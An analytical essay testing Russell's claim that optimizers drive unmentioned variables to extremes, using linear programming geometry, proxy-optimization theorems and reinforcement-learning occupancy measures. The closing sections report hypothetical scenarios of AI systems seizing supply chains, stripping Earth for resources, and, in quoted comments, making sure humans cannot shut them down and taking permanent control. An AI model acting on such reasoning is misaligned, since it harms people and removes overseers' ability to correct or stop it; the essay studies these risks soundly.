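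The second step fails in one dimension because we can't rotate an arrow on a line without leaving the line. So a single variable at one end of its range stays at an end when we convert speed to pace or make any other continuous invertible change of scale.

At an interior point, no variable in a smooth coordinate system can be at its maximum or minimum. A smooth coordinate system is a set of variables related to the original ones by a smooth change with a smooth inverse. The partial derivatives of such a variable with respect to the original ones can't all be zero, because the matrix of partial derivatives would then have a row of zeros and no inverse. The variable therefore increases in some direction and decreases in the opposite one, and from an interior point we can take a small step either way.

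Distance from an interior point is smallest at that point, but it can't be part of a smooth coordinate system there because its graph has a sharp tip, like a cone's. Squared distance is smooth, but all its slopes at the point are zero, so it can't be part of one either.

By contrast, at every boundary point of a convex set, some linear variable is extreme. When a ball is thrown as far as possible, neither its horizontal nor its vertical speed is at its limit, but their sum is at its maximum, about 14.1 metres per second. If the set is not convex, we may need a nonlinear variable. For instance, at a point on the inner edge of a crescent, there may be no extreme linear variable, but the distance from the centre of the missing circle is at its minimum.

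So an optimum on the boundary makes it possible for a variable in some well-behaved description to be extreme, but the variables we use may not be.

### Cubes

The shape of the feasible set and the number of dimensions strongly affect how often an arbitrarily chosen variable is extreme.

Imagine a control panel with n sliders, each of which an optimizer can set anywhere from −1 to 1. The feasible set is an n-dimensional cube. Suppose the optimizer chooses a corner, so every slider is at one of its ends. A weighted sum of the sliders is at its maximum there only if every slider at 1 has a positive weight and every slider at −1 has a negative weight. If the weights are random, with each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of this is 2⁻ⁿ. All the signs could also be the other way round, which puts the sum at its minimum, so the chance of an extreme is

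2 × 2⁻ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ.

When every slider is at its limit, the chance that a random mixture of them is also extreme is 1/2 for two sliders, 1/4 for three and 1/512 for ten. If we describe ten such sliders by ten independently chosen random mixtures, there is a 98% chance that none of the mixtures is extreme.

Friedlander and colleagues consider the reverse situation, in which the objective is random. A corner's chance of being optimal is the share of all directions that its normal cone covers. For an n-dimensional cube, each normal cone contains the directions with one pattern of signs, so each corner has the same chance, 2⁻ⁿ. They also show that for any bounded set with flat sides, a random linear objective has a single optimum at a corner with probability 1. However, a variable chosen at random is rarely extreme at that corner.

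(Changing the units of the sliders doesn't affect these numbers for the cube. It stretches the weights but leaves their signs alone, and only the signs matter.)

A variable could still be very close to the end of its range without reaching it, but this is also unlikely when there are many dimensions. With 100 sliders and random weights whose squares add up to 1, the mixture at a corner is typically about 1 in size, because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel. Its largest possible value is the sum of the sizes of the weights, which is about √(200/π), or 8, so the mixture is typically only about an eighth of the way from the middle of its range to the end.

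The figure of 8 comes from a theorem in *A new look at random projections of the cube* (Kabluchko, Prochno and Thäle, 2019). When n is large, the shadow of an n-dimensional cube in a random direction is close to a ball of radius √(2n/π), which is about 8 when n = 100. On a line, the shadow is an interval of that half-length. On a plane, the shadow of a 100-dimensional cube is almost a round disc, and most of the cube's corners fall near the middle of it.

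Physicists draw shadows like this to picture the states of a system made of many two-way parts, such as tiny magnets that point up or down. Each state is a corner of a cube. In *Orthogonal projections of hypercubes*, Horiike and Fujishiro (2025) project the corners onto a page to show each state's energy and the paths the system takes between states. A mixture of many two-way parts usually has an ordinary value. For example, of all the ways to set 100 on/off switches, about 96% have between 40 and 60 switches on, even though every switch is at one of its limits.

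### Balls

When the feasible set is a ball, the optimum is extreme in almost no variables. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and is centered at the origin, and the objective has direction c, a vector of length 1. The best point is c itself, on the surface. A variable with direction w, also of length 1, ranges from −1 to 1, and its value at the best point is w · c, the cosine of the angle between w and c. A variable at 10° to the objective is therefore 98% of the way from the middle of its range to the end, and a variable at 60° is halfway.

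If the objective is the first variable, x₁, all the other original variables are perpendicular to it. The objective omits them, and the optimizer sets each one to 0, the middle of its range. Russell's claim therefore fails here for every omitted variable, even without a change of variables. Weisstein notes that the normal cone at a smooth boundary point is a single ray, so the only linear variables that can be extreme there are positive or negative multiples of the objective.

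In a 100-dimensional ball, a random mixture of the variables is typically about a tenth of the way from the middle of its range to the end, similar to the eighth for the cube. So with many dimensions, a typical random mixture looks ordinary whether or not the feasible set has corners. Corners matter much more for variables that line up with the cube's sides.

### When people care about mixtures

If the quantities people care about are mixtures of many decisions, an optimizer can push every decision to its limit and still leave those quantities near the middle of their ranges. This is a reason to doubt that the optimizer's choice will look extreme to the people affected. But real quantities are not random mixtures of decisions, and the differences can make extremes much more likely.

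First, a quantity may depend on only a few of the sliders. On a cube, a mixture of m sliders with random signs is extreme with probability 2¹⁻ᵐ, however many other sliders there are, so a quantity that depends on just two of 100 sliders is extreme half the time. A quantity can also depend mostly on one slider. If one slider has 90% of the total weight, the mixture is always at least 80% of the way from the middle to an end, because the other sliders can cancel at most 10 of those 90 percentage points.

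A quantity can also be closely related to the objective. Suppose a factory has 100 machines, each of which adds to output and uses electricity. A manager who cares only about output runs every machine at full speed. Total electricity use is a mixture of 100 variables, but it is at its maximum because running any machine faster increases both output and electricity use. If running half of the machines reduced output, the manager would switch those off, and electricity use would be about half of its maximum. So the figure of an eighth is a fair guide only for quantities that are mostly unrelated to the objective. Energy use, pollution and cost often increase with nearly everything a factory does.

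### When people care about what the constraints limit

People will see extremes if the quantities they care about are the ones the constraints limit. *LP Formulation and Geometry* explains that in a problem with n variables and linear constraints, at least n independent constraints hold with equality at any corner. Each one limits some linear combination of the variables, and at the corner that combination has reached its limit. These limited quantities therefore always include a full set of variables that are all extreme at the corner. On the farm, these are planted area and potatoes.

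A real problem shows both cases at once. In the 1940s, the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that would meet an adult's needs for calories and eight nutrients, using 77 foods at 1939 prices. The optimal diet costs about $39.66 a year and contains only wheat flour, navy beans, cabbage, spinach and a little liver. The other 72 foods are at their minimum, zero. Calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C are exactly at their required minimums. That makes 72 + 5 = 77 constraints that hold with equality, the number needed for a corner in 77 dimensions.

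The other four nutrients are not at their limits. The diet provides about 147 grams of protein a day, compared with a requirement of 70, and about 60 milligrams of iron, compared with a requirement of 12. The diet would seem extreme to someone who likes eggs, milk or fruit, because the optimizer removed all of them, even though its protein content is not extreme.

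## The corner-solution argument, premise by premise

The farmer who wanted only wheat planted no potatoes, because every hectare of potatoes would have taken the place of a hectare of wheat. Defenders of Russell's claim usually have this kind of competition in mind. For an optimizer that sets its variables directly, as the farmer does with her fields, the argument goes like this:

1. A given list of variables describes every possible choice.
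2. The objective depends on only some of them.
3. Every variable uses up some of a shared, limited resource, and each has its own lower bound.
4. The optimizer therefore pushes the remaining variables down to their lower bounds.
5. People care about at least one of these remaining variables.
6. It is bad for that variable to be at its lower bound.

If all of this is true, the choice that scores best on the objective is bad for people.

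### Why the unmentioned variables fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that step 4 follows from the steps before it. In their model, a state is a list of L attributes. A state is feasible if its cost C(s) is at most zero and each attribute sᵢ is at or above its own lower bound bᵢ. The cost is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes and is also continuous and strictly increasing in each of them. They showed that if the optimizer keeps improving the proxy until the state settles at a point s*, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound at s*.

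The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound at s*.
2. Lower k slightly and leave all the other attributes as they are. The new state respects the lower bounds, because k had room to fall.
3. The proxy stays the same, since it doesn't depend on k. The cost goes down, since it rises and falls with k.
4. Spend the saving on an attribute j that the proxy does mention. Because the cost has no jumps, a small enough increase in j stays within the limit.
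5. The proxy is now higher than it was at s*, so s* was not the best feasible state after all.

The argument depends on the chosen list of attributes in three places. "Leave all the other attributes as they are" has no meaning until we know what the others are. Lowering k is allowed only because k's bound doesn't depend on the other attributes. And lowering k reduces the cost only because the cost rises with k.

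The ball from the earlier example shows what happens when the cost does not rise steadily. Treat the speed limit as the shared resource. To cover a distance R with a peak height h, the thrower needs a speed v such that

v² = 2gh + gR²/(8h).

For a given distance, the first term rises with height and the second falls. Very flat and very high throws both need more speed than one in between, and the height that needs the least speed is h = R/4. For the longest throw, that is the 2.55 metres found earlier, in the middle of the range of heights.

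With a single shared limit, then, an optimizer sets the unmentioned variables to the values that leave the most of the resource for the mentioned ones. For each variable, that value is the lower bound if resource use always rises with the variable, and the upper bound if it always falls. If resource use first falls and then rises, the value may lie between the bounds. If resource use doesn't depend on the variable, moving it frees none of the resource.

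In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own recommender-system example, the cost can also fall and then rise. They model users' finite attention by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Maximizing the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality sets each of these to about 7.07 and sets content diversity and community well-being to 0. The four attributes then total 14.1, compared with 20 if each were 5. But a square rises with its attribute only when the attribute is positive. If diversity could go down to −10, the optimizer would still choose 0, now the middle of the range. The example fits the theorem only if no attribute can be negative.

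The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the proof assumes nothing about true utility, so it also covers a proxy that is merely correlated with what people want. Suppose people care only about x, and a system maximizes y because the two usually go together. If both use the same resource, x ends up at its minimum, and the correlation disappears. Neth also stresses that the theorem describes only where the optimizer ends up, not how long it takes to get there or what happens on the way.

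### Happiness and beauty

Neth illustrates the theorem with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be below 0, and together they must satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

True utility is x + y. Each extra unit of a feature takes twice as much of the resource as the unit before, so an even split is best. The best state has 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, which makes each feature about 3.32 and true utility about 6.64. If beauty is too hard to measure, we might maximize happiness alone. The optimizer then sets beauty to 0, which still takes 1 unit of the resource, and puts the other 19 into happiness. The result is about (4.25, 0), where true utility is only 4.25.

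We can also describe these states by the amounts of resource spent, a = 2ˣ on happiness and b = 2ʸ on beauty. The limit becomes a + b ≤ 20, with a and b both at least 1. Happiness is log₂ a, which increases with a, so the optimizer chooses a = 19 and b = 1. Spending on beauty is at its minimum, just as beauty was. The curved edge of the feasible set is now a straight line with the balanced state (10, 10) at its midpoint, but the proxy's optimum is at a corner in both descriptions.

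Every premise still holds when we rescale each feature separately like this. If we replace each feature with an increasing function of itself, the cost still rises in every feature, each feature still has its own lower bound, and the proxy still omits the same features. A decreasing function only reverses the direction, so if we recorded ugliness, −y, instead of beauty, y, the optimizer would push ugliness to its maximum.

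Suppose we keep happiness but replace beauty with the total T = x + y. The proxy is still x, so T is unmentioned. T ranges from 0 to 6.64 over the feasible set and is 4.25 at the proxy's optimum, almost two-thirds of the way up, so the theorem's conclusion is false for this pair of variables.

The proof fails when we try to lower T while holding happiness fixed. T is well above its smallest possible value, but lowering it would make beauty negative. The constraint that beauty is at least 0 has become T ≥ x, which involves both variables. The cost also no longer rises in both variables. With T fixed at 4, raising happiness from 1 to 2 lowers beauty from 3 to 2, and the cost drops from 10 to 8.

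The theorem compares states by whether one has at least as much of every feature as another. *On the linearity of order-isomorphisms* (Lemmens, van Gaans and van Imhoff, 2019) proves that if an invertible change from all lists of non-negative numbers to such lists preserves this comparison in both directions, it can only replace each feature by an increasing function of itself and perhaps reorder the features. Mixing features therefore always changes the comparison. For example, a state with happiness 2 and beauty 2 does not have at least as much of both as a state with happiness 1 and beauty 3, because it has less beauty. If the features are instead happiness and the total of the two, the first state does have at least as much of both, since it has more happiness and an equal total.

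| Step of the argument | After separate rescaling | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| A given list describes the choices | Same list on new scales | Different list |
| The objective depends on only some variables | Still true | May be false |
| All variables use a shared resource | Still true, though some costs may rise as the variable falls | The limit remains, but the cost may not rise in every variable |
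| Each variable has its own lower bound | Still true, or an upper bound if the scale is reversed | May become a joint constraint |
| The unmentioned variables end at their bounds | Still true | May be false |
| People care about an unmentioned variable | Still true | They care about the same things, but the new objective may mention them |
| That variable's bound is bad | Still true | The outcome is equally bad, but may not be at a bound of any listed variable |

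### The part that needs no coordinates

Part of the argument doesn't require a list of variables. A point is critical for a smooth objective f if f's rate of change there is zero in every direction. If a point in the interior of the feasible set is not critical, f increases in some direction, and a small enough step that way stays in the set. So if f has no critical points in the interior, any maximum must be on the boundary.

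A smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse cannot create or remove a critical point. By the chain rule, the slopes in the new variables are the old slopes multiplied by an invertible matrix, so they are all zero exactly when the old ones are.

At a maximum on the boundary, some limit must be stopping the optimizer. Write each constraint as gᵢ ≤ 0, and call it active if gᵢ is exactly 0 at the maximum. Under mild conditions,

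df = μ₁ dg₁ + … + μₘ dgₘ,

where the multipliers μᵢ are zero for inactive constraints and at least zero for active ones. Here df, the differential of f, is the rule that gives the rate of change of f along any small step. If a step increases f, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The step therefore pushes some active constraint past its limit. Optimization theorists call these the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions.

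Textbooks usually state the KKT conditions for lists of numbers. Bergmann and Herzog (2018), in *Intrinsic formulation of KKT conditions and constraint qualifications on smooth manifolds*, prove them for spaces such as a sphere, which no single coordinate system covers smoothly. They also show that a local optimum in one smooth coordinate system is a local optimum in every other. Their results don't require a way of measuring distance. The direction of steepest increase depends on how we measure distance, and so on our units, but the rate of change along a given step does not.

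At the proxy's optimum in Neth's example, two constraints are active, the resource limit and the lower bound on beauty. With happiness and beauty as the variables, the condition is

dx = μ₁ ln 2 (19 dx + dy) + μ₂ (−dy),

which gives μ₁ = 1/(19 ln 2), or about 0.076, and μ₂ = 1/19, or about 0.053. With happiness and the total as the variables, it is

dx = μ₁ ln 2 (18 dx + dT) + μ₂ (dx − dT),

and the multipliers come out the same. They measure how much the optimizer would gain if we relaxed each limit slightly. An extra unit of resource would buy roughly 0.076 units of happiness, and each unit off the lower bound on beauty would at first buy about 0.053. So even when we use the total, which is not at an extreme, the lower bound on beauty is still one of the two limits that stop the optimizer.

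This result is weaker than the theorem about unmentioned attributes because it shows only that the optimum is on the boundary, not that it is at a corner. When the feasible set is a solid ball, only one constraint is active at the optimum, and the unmentioned variables can all be in the middle of their ranges.

The result also fails to apply if the objective has a critical point inside the feasible set, as it may when the optimizer is aiming for a target. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* imagines an AI that should keep widget production v at 15 and receives the score −(v − 15)². The slope of this score is zero at 15, so the best choice can be an interior one. But if production varies at random, the average score is

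−variance(v) − (mean(v) − 15)².

Lower variance always improves this score. If the AI can influence both the mean and the variance, the score has no critical point as a function of the two, and the AI will push the variance as low as it can. According to the post, it might do this by building excess capacity or taking control of its supply chains.

### Is the corner bad?

Pushing an attribute to its lower bound may do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the resulting state "may not even be suboptimal". To show that it is bad, they add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and have a true utility of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds, is bounded and includes its own edge. Roughly, if we change the world far enough in any direction, it either exceeds the cost limit or has a true utility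 below u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when incomplete proxies can do unlimited damage. For any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, optimization ends below that level if the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. We can see this in Neth's example by moving the lower bound on beauty:

| Lowest permitted beauty | Happiness at the proxy's optimum | True utility |
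|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness hardly improves, while beauty falls without limit.

Neth gives another example in which Compactness fails. The limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x always allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility. However low the bound on x, the state with the most y is also the best state, so the incomplete proxy does no harm.

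Neth has two objections to Compactness. One is that it doesn't guarantee harm in any actual case, because the real lower bounds may not be low enough. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, true utility starts at 4, and maximizing happiness alone raises true utility to 4.25. The lower bound on beauty stops the optimizer before it does net damage.

The other objection is that Compactness rules out reasonable utility functions, including any that has a lower limit. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Every state now has a utility above 0, so the set of affordable states with a utility of at least 0 includes states with arbitrarily low happiness and beauty. Compactness fails because that set is unbounded. Yet the proxy still leads to the same corner, and people still prefer the balanced state to that corner.

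Neth proposes two conditions to replace Compactness. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest possible true utility, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum. Together with the theorem, this implies that the proxy's optimum is never the best state. Neth defends the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed supply of resources, where a good bargain would not leave everyone the proxy ignores with the bare minimum.

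Minimal Balance doesn't imply that using the proxy is worse than doing nothing. It holds in the example where both features start at 2, yet using the proxy makes people better off there. Neth therefore adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum and that every feasible state in which this feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Together with the theorem, this implies that completely optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than they were. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, the condition holds, and true utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

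Neth gives the everyday example of a university department that counts publications. The department may gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of completely insignificant papers would make up for the lost significance.

Actual Balance is close to a precise statement of the premise that the bound is bad, but it doesn't prove it. Whether we should accept the premise depends on the feature and on how low its minimum really is. I expect it to hold for breathable air and to be much less certain for, say, the number of flower beds in a city.

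The three conditions also depend to different degrees on how we measure utility. If Compactness holds, it still holds when we multiply utility by a positive number and add a constant, but, as the example shows, it may fail under other changes that keep the same ranking of states. Actual Balance still holds under any change that keeps the ranking, since it depends only on which states are better than others. Minimal Balance still holds under any change that keeps the same states at the top, even if all the others are reordered.

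Measuring how much we lose by using a proxy requires more than a ranking. Neth defines one loss relative to the best feasible state and another relative to the starting state. In the example, the first loss is about 2.40. The second is 1.75 if both features start at 3 and −0.25 (a gain) if both start at 2.

All these results change the utility function and keep the features fixed. If we change the features instead, Actual Balance can go from false to true. Start again with happiness and beauty both at 2. The condition fails for beauty, because the state (4.25, 0) has beauty at its minimum and is better than the start. Now describe the states by happiness and the total. The total is unmentioned and starts at 4. It is at its minimum only when happiness and beauty are both 0, which is clearly worse, so Actual Balance holds. But maximizing happiness still raises true utility from 4 to 4.25. This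 doesn't contradict Neth's result, since the theorem it relies on doesn't apply to the total. It does mean that we can't check Actual Balance alone and conclude that a proxy is harmful. We also have to check that the features are of the right kind. (Cross and colleagues avoid features altogether by defining human values on whole states of the world.)

### Do resource costs pick out the variables?

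A defender of the argument could reply that mixtures such as the total are irrelevant because only the variables that compete for resources matter, and facts about the world determine which variables those are. If a farmer has no use for potatoes, the potatoes will disappear whether her supplier records crops or records water and fertilizer.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem to a powerful AI that maximizes consumption of one good, C₁, when people also need another, C₂. Both come out of the same output, so every unit of C₂ leaves less for C₁ or for investment. The AI therefore sets C₂ to its minimum, typically zero. C₂ could be fresh water or oxygen, and describing the economy by C₁ and the total C₁ + C₂ instead would not give people any more of it.

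*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) generalizes the reply. Its model divides a universe into regions where an agent can act and gain or use resources. Suppose the agent's utility doesn't depend on what happens in one region. If actions there yield more resources than they use, and the surplus lets the agent achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal strategy exploits that region.

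Their toy version is a universe of bits. The agent tries to set as many bits as possible to 1 in the regions it cares about. Changing a bit uses one unit of energy, and the agent can get a unit by permanently destroying a bit. If there are enough zeros left to change elsewhere, every optimal strategy destroys all the bits in the region the agent is indifferent to, or all but one. The agent empties that region only because it can use the energy elsewhere.

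Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a real-world AI indifferent to humans would probably find Earth worth stripping for resources. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores about 100 million more. Even if space holds far more energy, the AI would leave Earth alone only if collecting Earth's energy used more resources than it was worth.

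I think this reply is largely right about why unmentioned things disappear. But resource costs alone don't determine which variables to use. Suppose we describe the farm by wheat x and water s = x + 2y, where y is the area of potatoes. The land used is (x + s)/2, which rises with both variables, just as it does with wheat and potatoes. Yet, as we saw, water is in the middle of its range at the best plan. The only condition wheat and water don't meet is having separate lower bounds, because the farm can't use less water than its wheat needs.

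The defender therefore has to appeal to lower bounds as well as costs, and far fewer lists of variables qualify under both. Suppose two lists each allow every combination of non-negative values before we impose the shared limit, and a linear change of variables connects them. This change preserves comparisons of "more of everything", so by the result of Lemmens and colleagues it can only rescale and reorder the variables. The argument therefore works for essentially one list among linear descriptions.

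Whether variables have separate bounds can depend on the optimizer's abilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers a case where nobody yet knows how to produce C₁ without C₂. The AI leaves C₂ alone until someone discovers the necessary technology, then cuts it. A more capable optimizer may be able to separate things that always came together before. There may also be no natural way to divide up the world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their assumption of independent regions is not entirely realistic, because physics has no intrinsic boundaries between regions.

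Even if costs and bounds do settle the list, its variables will be quantities measured in units like hectares, tonnes and joules. People care directly, or almost directly, about some of these, such as oxygen and fresh water. But beauty and a community's well-being each depend on many resources at once, and can have ordinary values even when every one of those resources is at a limit. The defender still has to show that things like these decline when the resources do.

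## From decision vectors to world states

A farmer who decides to plant 10 hectares of wheat gets 10 hectares of wheat, so her decision and its outcome are the same thing. Most agents affect outcomes less directly, by controlling something such as a valve or a motor, and the outcome depends on how the world responds. People care mainly about the outcome, which can be extreme even when the action is ordinary, or vice versa.

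### Actions and their outcomes

Suppose a heater can only be fully on or fully off, and it is 0 °C outside. If the heater stayed on, the room would eventually settle at 40 °C, and if it stayed off, the room would cool to 0 °C. Either way, the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.72) every ten hours. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room cools to 19.5 °C and off when it warms to 20.5 °C. Each half of this cycle takes

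10 × ln(20.5/19.5) ≈ 0.5 hours.

The heater's power is always at one end of its range, while the temperature stays near the middle of its own range. If we count "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, the temperature is 40 °C times a weighted average of the heater's past settings, in which recent settings count most. Because the temperature combines many decisions, it can have a moderate value even when every decision is at a limit.

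The reverse happens when a ball is thrown at a given speed, because an intermediate launch angle sends it the maximum distance.

An interior decision can have a boundary outcome only where the rate at which small adjustments move the outcome falls to zero in some direction. If that rate were above zero in every direction, the outcome could move a little any way, so it would be interior too. For example, at a launch angle of 45°, which gives the greatest distance, one more degree reduces the distance by only 0.06%, while at 20° it adds about 4%.

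A boundary decision can have an interior outcome as long as several decisions lead to that outcome. A heater with a half-power setting would also hold the room at 20 °C. A continuous invertible change of variables keeps boundary points on the boundary, but that guarantee does not apply here because different decisions often produce the same outcome.

### Network weights

Training a neural network optimizes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Some critics of Russell's claim point out that training mostly leaves these weights at moderate values, although certain weights that rescale signals inside the network can grow into the hundreds. In one idealized case, where the network is extremely wide and starts from suitable random weights, the average change in a weight approaches zero.

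This is a fair point against anyone who expects every optimized number to become huge. But weights are poor examples of the variables Russell had in mind, which are the ones the objective leaves out. The training objective normally depends on nearly all the weights, and they usually have no largest or smallest permitted value.

The size of a weight can also be an accident of description. Take a tiny network that turns a number x into

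w₂ × max(0, w₁x).

The network returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, both with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and with w₁ = 1,000 and w₂ = 0.001. No test of its behaviour could distinguish the two versions, although in the second, one weight is a million times larger than the other. Training by small steps up the slope of the objective doesn't tend to move the network from one version toward the other, because the slope in that direction is zero. This agrees with the corner-solution argument, in which an optimizer pushes an unmentioned variable to its bound only if doing so frees something useful.

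Small changes in weights can also add up to a large change in behaviour. Suppose an output is the sum of N weights, each multiplied by 1 or −1, divided by √N. Moving every weight by 1/√N in the right direction raises the output by 1. With a million weights, each moves by only 0.001. So a network with moderate weights can still run a heater at full power forever.

The same critics make a separate point about GPT-3, an early large language model. Its developers heavily optimized it to predict text, but it does not act to make its predictions easier. If someone asked it to choose its training material, it would not default to the most predictable text available. We therefore can't assume that a trained network pursues the objective its developers used to train it. If it does pursue some objective in the world, we have to look at its actions and their results to learn which variables it pushes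 to extremes.

### Policies and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Researchers describe an agent's behaviour by its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment.

Suppose a room can be at 10, 20 or 30 °C. Every hour, an agent can heat the room by 10 °C, cool it by 10 °C, or hold it where it is. Cooling at 10 °C and heating at 30 °C do nothing. The room starts at 10 °C, and the agent earns 1 point for every hour at 20 °C. A point loses 10% of its value with each hour of delay, so the discount factor γ is 0.9.

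A policy's occupancy measure records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later hours counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over the hours t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. If the agent always heats at 10 °C and holds at 20 °C, the entry for heating at 10 °C is 0.1, because this happens only in the first hour. The entry for holding at 20 °C is 0.9, and the other seven are 0.

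If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the expected reward, scaled by the same factor, is

J = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a).

This is a weighted sum, so expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, however complicated the environment is. It is usually not linear in the action probabilities. Suppose the agent heats at 10 °C with some probability each hour, holds otherwise, and stays at 20 °C once it gets there:

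| Chance of heating each hour at 10 °C | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/11 | 0.45 |
| 1/2 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

A policy that heats with a chance of only 1 in 11 reaches half of the maximum, yet its occupancy measure is exactly halfway between those for never heating and always heating.

We can also recover the policy from the occupancy measure. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that, for every state the agent visits, we divide the entry for each action by the state's total. Action probabilities and occupancy measures therefore describe the same behaviour and are related by a nonlinear change of variables.

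*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of all possible occupancy measures as a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. Every point in it is a mixture of the points for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The room has 27 such policies, but they give only seven different occupancy measures, because what an agent would do at 30 °C makes no difference if it never reaches that temperature.

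*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that these points are exactly the vertices. Suppose the point for a deterministic policy were a mixture of two others. Its entry for every unused action is 0, and occupancies can't be negative, so the other two must also have 0 there. Their policies therefore take the same actions in the states they visit, so all three points are the same. Conversely, every vertex is the only optimal point for some reward. Every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, so the vertex must be the point for that policy.

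A linear objective on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some vertex, so for any reward, some best policy is at a vertex. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that vertices also correspond to deterministic policies for undiscounted long-run averages, as long as each policy has a single set of states that keep recurring.

### The middle temperature is at a vertex too

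The agent that earns points at 20 °C has one best occupancy measure, and it is a vertex. If we rewarded the agent for hours at 30 °C instead, the best policy would be to heat at every opportunity, and its occupancy measure would also be a vertex. If an agent's occupancy measure is a vertex, we can infer only that its choices don't need to be random, not whether the room is hot, cold or in between.

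The room's average temperature, with later hours again counting for less, is another linear variable on the polytope. It ranges from 10 °C, if the agent never heats, to 27.1 °C, if it always does. Under the best policy for 20 °C, it is 19 °C, just above the middle of its range.

Russell's claim nevertheless mostly holds if we use the occupancies as variables. The objective depends only on the three occupancies for actions at 20 °C. Of the other six, five are at their minimum of zero. The sixth, for heating at 10 °C, is above zero because the agent has to heat the room once to reach 20 °C. The five are at zero for the same reason that corner solutions arise in general. The occupancies cannot be negative and must sum to 1, so time spent elsewhere reduces the time spent at 20 °C. The agent therefore minimizes its time in states that earn nothing, whether those states are physically extreme or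 ordinary.

Another constraint can make the best policy random. Suppose a rule limits the room to being at 20 °C or above for at most 45% of the time, discounted in the same way. Every deterministic policy that obeys the rule leaves the room at 10 °C forever and earns nothing. Heating with probability 1/11 earns 0.45, the most the rule allows. The rule cuts through the polytope and creates new vertices, some of which belong to random policies.

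Karwowski and colleagues use the polytope to explain how optimizing a proxy can first help and then harm. The true reward and the proxy are both linear, so each has a fixed direction of steepest increase. If the angle between these directions is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction from an interior point raises both rewards. At the boundary, the agent has to turn and follow the edge of the polytope, which may lower the true reward. In simulations with many environments and randomly chosen rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Stopping early enough prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

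The harm here does come from reaching the boundary of what policies can achieve, but no physical quantity has to be at its limit.

### Worlds an agent cannot reset

PonPonPon argues in *AGI is likely to be cautious* that Russell's claim applies to a setting where an optimizer can give its variables any values, in any order. In the real world, many states can't be reached from others. If Earth fell into a black hole, no action could bring it back. An agent also doesn't know its environment perfectly. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible might hesitate to use up the solar system, since unknown physics could make this a poor plan, or distant adversaries might notice its power use and destroy it. PonPonPon expects such an AI to gather knowledge first, avoid changes it can't undo, and make paperclips only from resources it can safely spare.

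PonPonPon would be "very surprised" to find a result about extreme values for agents of this kind. The vertex theorem is such a result, although the values it concerns are how often an agent takes each action in each state. It also holds when the agent is uncertain about its environment, as long as the agent can assign probabilities to the environments it might be in. We can then treat everything it has observed so far as part of the state, and some best policy is still deterministic. PonPonPon's objection does succeed against the further step from a vertex to physical extremes, which the theorem does not support.

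An example suggests how far caution might go. An AI could drain a lake and use the site to make 100 tonnes of paperclips, but it could never refill the lake. There is a 20% chance that an intact lake would eventually be worth 1,000 tonnes, and otherwise it is worth nothing. A survey that costs 10 tonnes would settle the question. Draining the lake at once yields 100 tonnes, and leaving it alone yields 200 on average. Surveying first yields

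0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 270.

So the AI surveys the lake, but four times out of five it then drains it. If the lake had less than about a 1.1% chance of being valuable, the AI would drain it without a survey. Uncertainty delays the extreme outcome and sometimes prevents it, but only when the lake might be useful for making paperclips.

PonPonPon doesn't claim that caution would save us. An AI might store human DNA so it could recreate people if it needed them, and then regard killing everyone as reversible. PonPonPon also expects the AI to mass-produce paperclips eventually.

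One commenter replied that PonPonPon had not examined whether gathering information might itself lead to extremes. Another gave the example of an AI that wants to discover what is in distant parts of the universe. It might want a large share of Earth's resources to build a better telescope, and it would want to be sure people couldn't shut it down in the meantime. A third said that permanent control over Earth is "not extreme by cosmic standards", and that an AI could achieve it without killing anyone and then take its time deciding whether killing people would be a mistake.

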